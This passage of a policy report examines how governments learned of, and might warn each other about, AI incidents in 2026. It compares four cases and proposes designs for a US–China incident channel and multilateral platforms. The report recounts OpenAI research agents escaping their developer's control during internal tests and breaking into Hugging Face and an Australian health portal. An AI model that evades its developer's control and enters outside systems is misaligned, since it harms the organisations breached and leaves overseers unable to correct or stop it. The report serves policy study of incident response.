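OpenAI sent its message to a public mailbox that security researchers normally use to report flaws in Services Australia's websites. Albanese later complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about this and the delay. The choice of mailbox makes some sense if OpenAI thought of Services Australia as another website owner. It had promised in July to notify the owners of affected services directly, and in this case the owner was a government. Australian officials then took five days to get the email to the agency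 best placed to investigate it. Contact points between governments would have solved this problem only if companies could use them too, or had to tell their own government, which could then use them.

The harm appears to have been slight. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reported that Australia was still investigating whether the agent had entered three other government sites. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also covers the government's criticism of OpenAI's response.

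It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the US government about the breach between 11 August and 10 September, or whether the government passed anything on. If American officials knew and did not tell Australia, they failed to warn one of their closest allies about an American company's agent. No law clearly settled whether Australia had to be told. California's duty to report a loss of control would not have applied, because nobody had died or been injured. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to Brussels, which does not have to forward them to Australia.

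Albanese announced the breach to journalists in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Most other governments presumably found out from the news. Some run similar portals, which OpenAI's agents could also have visited.

### Hugging Face and the eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues published their criteria for escalating AI incidents in April, so they could not include the Hugging Face intrusion among their test cases. The classification below is this report's own and applies the questions to what was publicly known on three dates.

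| Question | 16 July: source unknown | 21 July: OpenAI identified | 23 September: Australian breach public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Weapon, stolen weights or loss of control? | Unknown | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| 5. Severe harm? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
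| 6. Does its spread call for action abroad? | Perhaps: users worldwide | Perhaps: users worldwide | Yes: harm in two countries |
| Result | Alert | Alert or escalate | Escalate |

The last two questions, on irreversible harm and near misses, do not affect the result. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models it offers the public, which keeps the severity low. But the incident still qualifies for an alert because the company advised all its users, who live in many countries, to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts.

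The third question is the difficult one because its detailed and summary versions could give different answers. Under the detailed version, an incident counts as loss of control if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. By 21 July, OpenAI could plausibly have said that it was back in control, and a week later it announced that it had deactivated the research model. But the summary by Gomez and colleagues describes the same trigger as a system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer". These agents had plainly evaded OpenAI's control for at least two days, so under that wording the case would go straight to escalation.

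Escalation seems the better answer, and 16 July seems the right date for it. A capable agent had just broken into a company, and no developer had said it could stop the agent, so an official working through the questions would have had to write "unknown". The rule should treat an unclaimed agent as out of control until somebody shows otherwise. This would cause some false alarms, since criminals also run AI agents without claiming them, but other governments would probably want to hear about a capable criminal agent too.

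The time limits in the fourth question would have caused problems here, as they would have with the Russian influence campaign. The Australian breach happened 23 days before the one at Hugging Face, within the 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause. But OpenAI did not find it until August, and Australia did not hear of it until September. By then, an official checking the previous 30 days would have missed the Hugging Face breach. The case for escalating became strongest two months after the agents had been stopped.

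### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December, by contrast, the companies told their own government long before they told the public. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each discovered flaws in some of the mathematics used to keep online data private. No attack had occurred, but someone who learned the details might attempt one.

The companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by OpenAI, gives the order of events without the dates. The companies say they "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact times of discovery secret, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were.

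On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. It urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that eight American technology companies backed the call the same day. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet share the details.

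CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. Washington had briefed the agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), but the date of the briefing is unknown. Shortly before the American notice, the NCSC was telling organisations that neither rumours about broken encryption nor some unrelated research by Anthropic was a reason to change their plans, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The agency kept the same timetable after the notice, so its public advice does not show when it learned more.

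This is the only one of the four cases in which a government is known to have privately told another government, in this case a very close intelligence partner, about a specific AI-related danger. It is unknown whether Australia, Canada, New Zealand, any EU member or any other country received a similar briefing. Based on the public evidence, at least one American company learned about the weaknesses before most of the world's governments did.

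There are good reasons to limit who receives such a message. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak would help attackers before defenders had finished upgrading. Companies such as Cloudflare also protect users in many countries. The public notice gave every government the most important advice, which was to speed up the move to the new standards. Secrecy was not simply Anthropic's habit, since in July it had published other cryptographic findings that put no system in use at risk.

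Countries that were not briefed were still at a disadvantage, because a ministry that can't replace all its systems at once needs to know which algorithms are affected to decide what to fix first. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so each month of delay gives them more messages to collect. A government that intercepts foreign communications may gain when other countries are slow to act. There is no public evidence that this influenced Washington's decisions, but states that were not briefed cannot rule it out.

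Reporting a discovery can also harm the company. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both developers to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appeared to be continuing the research. If reports regularly led to such requests, some developers might test less or report later, much as countries that fear travel bans hesitate to report outbreaks.

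### The European Commission's questions

The reporting duty in its AI Act gave the EU the strongest legal claim to information about these incidents. Yet by mid-October, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). This was almost three months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

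These questions suggest that the Commission had not received a full account of the companies' testing and safeguards. It may still have received incident reports, since regulators often ask formally for things they already know in part. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the company reported the Hugging Face intrusion under the Act.

OpenAI may have had no duty to do so. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on serious harm, and the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Some lawyers argue that, because of its research exemption, the Act does not apply to such tests at all. If they are right, the law does not cover the stage at which the agents in both the Hugging Face and Australian cases escaped their limits.

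The Commission's questions resemble WHO's verification requests, but they go to companies rather than states, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer. Australia could protest to Altman and threaten legal consequences, but it had no comparable reporting system.

### How the warnings travelled

| Case | How the developer's own government learned | How other governments learned |
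|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From the company; date unknown | Britain through testing in April; others unknown |
| Hugging Face | From the victim by 16 July; from OpenAI at an unknown date | Apparently from company announcements and the press |
| Australian portal | Unknown | Australia by email from the company; others apparently from the press |
| Cryptography | From the companies; date withheld | Britain from Washington; others apparently from the public notice |

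No warning in these four cases is known to have passed through a multilateral body, and no government has said that it used the UN's directory of cyber contacts for any of them. Companies and the press did most of the warning. The one known message between governments went to an ally. China, India, Brazil and most of Africa seem to have depended entirely on what others chose to publish.

One clear advantage of publication was that it reached rivals and small states at the same time as allies. Hugging Face's post of 16 July came sooner than a warning through most notification systems would have, and its advice was specific enough for users to act on. Publishing worked partly because the company had already stopped the intrusion. A victim still under attack, or a government trying to trace a stolen model, would have much more reason to keep quiet.

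Britain appears at both ends of the table because it has a respected institute that tests models and an intelligence agency that Washington trusts. Few countries can acquire either quickly. Australia belongs to the same alliance as Britain and the United States, but it waited 84 days for an email.

Four cases can't show how well governments usually warn each other. They are known because somebody published them, and a confidential warning that worked might leave no public trace. Other incidents certainly occurred. Outlook India reports that OpenAI at first chose not to disclose some of its own, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents entered outside systems. The Hugging Face and Australian breaches came from the same company within a month of each other, so they are not really independent evidence. All the developers were American, so the cases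 don't show how Beijing would handle an incident at a Chinese company. None of the four is known to have caused serious harm abroad, which is when a government would have the most to lose by admitting what had happened.

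## Crisis lines between rivals and the US–China AI incident channel

The only AI warning known to have passed privately between governments in 2026 went from the United States to the United Kingdom, a close ally. Warning a rival is harder, but the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other for decades. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI.

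### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August.

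The line carried only text, despite its reputation as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators had time to translate and nobody had to interpret a tone of voice. Operators tested the link every hour.

Moscow and Washington first made serious use of their hotline in June 1967, exchanging about 20 messages while Israel fought its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson told the Soviet premier over the line that American aircraft were heading for the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A state could send a similar message to explain that an escaped AI agent is not an attack, though it might know less about what the agent was doing than Johnson knew about his aircraft.

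### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A line between leaders suits rare and dramatic messages. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine ones, the American center in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Duty officers work there day and night. A diplomat directs the American center and a senior military officer is the deputy, so the two departments that most need to understand a message are both represented.

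The centers mostly exchange messages that treaties require, in fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. Most were routine, such as news that a bomber had moved to another base, but the volume kept the equipment in use and the staff in practice. The UN tests its directory of cyber contacts only twice a year.

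In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration first did so on 31 October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. This was a protest to the suspected culprit, which already knew what it was doing. Evidently, states can end up using a cyber channel largely for accusations if nobody limits its purpose.

In 2023 Russia suspended New START and stopped most of its notifications, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. States are most likely to keep sending messages during a dispute when doing so protects them, and Russia did not want the United States to mistake a test for an attack.

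Even a timely message can fail to reach the people who need it within the receiving government. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket carrying scientific instruments off the Norwegian coast, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar operators.

### Lines that China left unanswered

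The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, reviews how these lines performed. China did not answer American calls on the leaders' line after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the line had rung for hours in an empty room.

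Officials must arrange a call on the defence link 48 hours in advance. The simulated AI attack took 25 minutes, so the attackers could have repeated it 115 times before the two sides spoke. China also did not use the link when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

Technical faults don't explain these silences. A Chinese official may not want to answer before the leadership has agreed on what to say. China has also treated contact between the two militaries as a favour it can withdraw. A faster line would not solve either problem.

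Regular meetings have a somewhat better record. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, naval and air officers discuss unsafe encounters and the rules for avoiding them. China suspended the talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two militaries have since met twice a year, most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, Global Times reported. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington earlier that month.

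The American and Chinese leaders agreed in September 2026 to go further by having their militaries sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The militaries were still working on it in November. Progress had been slow amid differing views within the American administration, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

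China sometimes warns the United States voluntarily. In September 2024, it notified the Pentagon before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test in decades. Japan said it had received no notice.

### From Woodside to Washington

The idea of an AI line dates from November 2023, when President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks between their governments. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought that Chinese officials naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology.

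Biden and Xi did agree in Peru that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested. Interest returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; China announces that the two governments will set up an AI dialogue |
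| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Washington has proposed a "notification mechanism" |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 26 September | China publishes its own text |
| 10 November | Bessent describes what he expects from the next round |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

After the Beijing summit, Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. An incident channel, by contrast, helps governments after something has gone wrong. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' reactions, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

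The proposal of 20 September covered AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's state news agency said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". Within five days, both leaders had accepted the idea but agreed on little else.

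### The American and Chinese texts

The American announcement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are only a few sentences long.

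| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed to establish it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Trigger, contact points, content and deadline | Not specified | Not specified |

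The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is probably harmless, but in technical usage superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than people. A government that wanted to stay silent about a weaker model could argue that the channel did not cover it. The agent that opened private files on Australia's health portal, for example, was dangerous but not superintelligent.

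Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what the messages would contain. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel.

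### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue, in remarks reported by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them.

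Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the two sides first to agree on grades of risk and on which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to comply, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). These are the account's suggestions, not a negotiating text, but they go well beyond a voluntary hotline.

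It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to begin") that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no other outlet appears to have given that date. On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. By 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that officials had met or what they had decided.

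Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could describe that as the promised exchange. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said that both men wanted at least minimal safeguards but "didn't go into definitions", according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (2026), which cites Reuters.

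Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. The two sides therefore have no text to consult if they later remember the conversation differently.

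On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about the channel's staff, its alert threshold, or what either side should do after an alert. Nothing published since seems to have changed that. The two governments may have settled more in private, but as far as outsiders can tell, they have so far only agreed to set up the channel.

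### A narrow channel or a standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published two designs that could fill the gaps. Elmgren and Koh propose a small, voluntary channel that would only carry messages, without limiting anyone's AI. Civilian agencies would run it because disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first.

The State Department could lead for the United States because it already runs the nuclear center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests leading companies' models, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The regulator could instead take the lead, which would get messages to technical staff sooner.

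Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, which then enters the network of an American power company. The Chinese regulator would send Washington the facts needed to recognise and stop the agent. Neither side would use the channel to argue about blame, exchange intelligence or debate AI policy. In quiet periods the two offices would exchange routine information, so that they would already have been in contact before the first real warning.

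The proposed trigger is narrower than this example may suggest. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Australian breach would not have met this definition, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably would not have either. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. His trigger would cover both kinds of case and seems better suited to preventing misunderstandings, since an intrusion can look like an attack long before it does large-scale damage.

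In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger structure modelled on the maritime talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both civilian and military. They would agree on definitions, share information regularly, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

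| Question | Narrow channel | Standing dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Sending time-sensitive messages | Regular meetings, which also produce a notification procedure |
| Definition of an incident | Proposed in advance | Worked out together |
| Military involvement | Kept out of the host agencies | Included in subgroups; existing defence channels handle physical military incidents |
| Companies | Reached through government | Represented in subgroups |
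| After an incident | Outside the channel's main task | Joint consultation and review |
| Main weakness | Little agreement on what messages mean | Meetings that either side can cancel |

The maritime talks are an encouraging model because they have lasted, with interruptions, since 1998. But they stopped for 20 months over a dispute that had nothing to do with safety at sea. Cancelling a meeting is an easy and visible way to show displeasure, so a duty office that quietly exchanges messages every week would be less tempting to suspend.

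The designs are fairly compatible. Elmgren and Koh would place their channel within or beside the official dialogue if the dialogue becomes permanent. The safest arrangement is probably a dialogue that writes the rules and a separate office that keeps working when the dialogue is suspended. That office would need a tested way to reach military commanders. Otherwise, a warning about an AI agent could fail to reach them, just as Russia failed to pass a warning to its radar operators in 1995.

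### Why start with two states

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A channel between the two governments would therefore connect the states most likely to have something to report. These states could also do the most damage by mistaking an accident for an attack.

Two governments also have fewer competing agendas to reconcile. The UN's cyber directory took nine years to open, whereas the US–China channel took less than three years to get from the Woodside summit to an agreement in principle. This comparison somewhat overstates the channel's advantage, because it has no publicly known equivalent of the UN directory's named contacts and regular tests.

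George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that other countries might follow the precedent. If they did so only in pairs, the number of channels would soon become unmanageable. With n states, each pair needs its own line:

number of lines = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Connecting every pair of states directly would take one line for two states, 45 for ten, and 18,528 for the UN's 193 members. Each member would have to maintain 192 lines, which small countries that struggle to staff one contact point could not do. If each member dealt with a single central office instead, 193 lines would be enough.

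A more immediate objection is that a bilateral channel leaves every other country uninformed. If the US–China channel had existed in the summer of 2026, it would not have helped Australia, and France would not have learned anything from it about Hugging Face. The United States would have been very unlikely to warn Beijing about the weaknesses in cryptography, and a warning to Beijing alone would have been useless to a ministry in Kenya or Brazil. Yuyuan Tantian also called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, although the account is linked to the Chinese state and has its own reasons for saying so.

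The channel is also exposed to disputes about trade and chips. United Daily News reports that officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, led by Bessent and He. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened controls on AI chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to them. According to Mint, Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent may be able to keep these disputes out of the AI dialogue, but Chinese officials raised export controls at Geneva and have good reason to do so again.

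Relations also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to have formal recognition, with provisions for renewal, partly so that it can outlast the leaders' current goodwill.

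The bilateral channel is still worth having because Washington and Beijing need a private way to ask whether an intrusion was deliberate, a question they would not ask frankly in front of a hundred other governments. A third country such as Australia needs to know the signs of an escaped agent and how to remove it. A US–China agreement could meet both needs by letting each side share the technical facts with third countries immediately while keeping the rest of the exchange private.

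### Whether a rival would believe the warning

Because a deliberate attacker could also claim that an AI agent had escaped, the value of the message depends on how often the sender would tell the truth and how often it would lie. Suppose an intrusion comes from state A, and officials in state B think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If A reports 90% of its accidents but would send the same message after 60% of its attacks, the chance that a reported accident is real is:

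(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The message has hardly changed anyone's mind. The table varies the invented figures and also shows what B should conclude if no message comes.

| A reports its accidents | A lies after an attack | Chance of an accident if A sends the message | Chance of an accident if A is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

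The second row shows how useful honest messages can be. A can make lying harder by including details that B can check against its own records, such as the addresses the agent used, when it acted and when it should stop. A long record of accurate routine messages also helps, though a state might build one to make a single valuable lie believable.

The last row describes a government whose companies don't tell it about their accidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, Washington could not have told anyone what OpenAI did not yet know. If Beijing assumed that Washington reported 90% of its accidents when the true figure was 40%, it would take silence to mean a 90% chance of an attack when the correct estimate was 60%. A crisis line can therefore make an undetected accident more dangerous, because the other side expects a call.

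Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh accept that weak reporting at home could cause misperceptions, but they would not wait for it to improve, because the risks are growing quickly. They are probably right that the two countries should start now, provided each government tells the other how much it can see of incidents at home.

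### Secrets and concessions

Other sceptics worry about what the United States would give away. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted China's claims to have little interest in human-level AI and wanted Washington to approach any talks with "clear-eyed expectations". The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Officials in Washington now think earlier agreements on trade and cyber security put American companies at a disadvantage.

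Elmgren and Koh reply that a government can demand concessions only if the other side wants the channel more. If both feel equally threatened, neither gains by withholding it. They see signs that China feels threatened too in its emergency planning and in Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control". A voluntary channel with no limits on AI also leaves little to bargain over. Their reply is convincing for a simple message line, but less so for a standing dialogue, where China could bring up the subject of chips at every meeting.

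In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal AI talks with China. The two countries nonetheless reached an agreement in September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, thought afterwards that the agreement's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, because China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

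Secrecy is the harder problem, because a detailed account of an accident may reveal what a model can do, how its developer tests it and where the safeguards failed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. This may be enough for an escaped agent, since defenders need to know how to recognise and block it, but not how its developer trained it.

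Stolen model weights are much harder to warn about, because a detailed warning might prompt a rival to look for a copy itself. Elmgren and Koh would include theft by third parties in the channel but handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. In the first days after a theft, however, the victim often cannot tell whether a state or a third party was responsible, and if the US government suspected China, it would probably keep quiet. The two states are therefore most likely to use the channel for accidents that the other side has already noticed.

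## Multilateral platforms that could carry AI warnings, 2025 to 2026

The US–China channel would not directly warn the UN's other 191 members, but many of them already belong to international bodies that deal with AI. To carry an urgent warning, such a body would need suitable members, a mandate that covers sharing risks, and contacts available at any hour. It would also need to keep some messages confidential and, ideally, be able to verify the warnings it receives. There is no public record that any multilateral body has carried an urgent warning about AI.

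### The UN's scientists and its annual dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments can discuss how to govern it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel will also issue thematic briefs as the technology changes.

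A brief can come out faster than an annual report, but it is still a scientific assessment. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("The greatest transfer of power in human history") mentions a brief that stresses the value of testing models in local languages, a useful point but not an urgent one.

The panel's independence could still be valuable in an emergency because its members, like the astronomers who issue asteroid warnings, could in principle speak without waiting for a government to decide. But no company or government has to tell the panel about an incident, so its members would often learn of one from the news. They could be more helpful a few days later by giving countries without their own experts an independent view of how serious the danger was.

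The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung, UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an AI debate before. No other AI forum reaches so many governments. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the meeting closed, and the next session was not due until 2027. Governments can use an annual meeting to agree on rules for warnings, but it is too infrequent for delivering the warnings themselves.

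The UN's directory of cyber contacts is better suited to delivering warnings. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network has caused a cyber incident, so governments could already use the directory to report it without a new agreement. They could probably report the theft of a model too. The directory would be a poor fit for a case in which a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, because nobody would have attacked a network. AI is at least on the agenda of the UN mechanism that now includes the directory. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026) records a roundtable on the subject, held alongside the mechanism's opening session on 20 July.

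### The OECD and the G7

The OECD has definitions of AI incidents, a standard report form and staff who know the subject. Governments could use these to compare incidents when there is no urgency. But the OECD has no known duty office for AI emergencies, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a statement from an authors' rights federation, notes that Italy announced the completion of a reporting mechanism for the code in December 2024, at the end of its G7 presidency. Companies volunteer to report on how well they follow the code, not on incidents. A company might describe its plan for dealing with stolen model weights, but the mechanism would not alert anyone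 to a theft.

G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on frontier AI when they met in Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. This request did not create a way to send warnings.

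The same summit showed how hard sharing information can be, even among allies. Days earlier, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic took the models offline on 12 June to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, and President Emmanuel Macron of France also wanted the countries' security agencies to work together smoothly. A government that won't let its allies use a model may be just as reluctant to explain how the model failed, and the allies would find a warning harder to use if they couldn't test their defences against the model.

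The G7 has no permanent secretariat to receive warnings, and the country that holds the presidency organises most of its work. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so any G7 role in passing on AI warnings will depend largely on whether the US government wants one.

### The government institutes that test models

The people best able to understand an AI warning probably work in the government institutes that test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members in November 2024, counting the EU: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

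Its members have run joint tests of AI agents, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on automated testing, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). This experience would help in an emergency. For example, if a government warned that thieves had copied a model that can find and exploit software flaws, an institute that had tested the model before release would already know roughly what it could do. The institute could then advise hospitals and power companies on what to protect first.

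Some institutes also handle confidential models, so they are used to keeping secrets. But they generally depend on developers for access, and many can't compel a company to answer questions. Their staff do not normally speak for the state. A warning sent to an institute would still have to reach the national cyber agency and probably the foreign ministry.

There is no sign that the network has been used this way. The United States, France and Australia were all founding members, and each had a direct interest in at least one of the incidents of summer 2026, yet Australia learned of its breach from an email to a public mailbox. The members set up the network to compare testing methods, so this is hardly a failure by them. China was not a founding member, a serious gap in any system meant to cover the main developers.

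### A human rights treaty with a clause on risks

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed. Under Article 25, parties must, "as appropriate", exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes risks that arise in research, which is relevant to AI warnings because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests.

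The article creates only a weak duty to warn. It sets no deadline, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide when to share. Officials would also have to see the danger as a matter of human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which is easier for an AI system that interferes in an election than for stolen model weights. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, which would give them an excuse not to share warnings in the most sensitive cases.

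The treaty takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It still lacked those ratifications in mid-2025. Once in force, it would bind only the countries that ratified it, so a signature alone creates no duty to exchange information.

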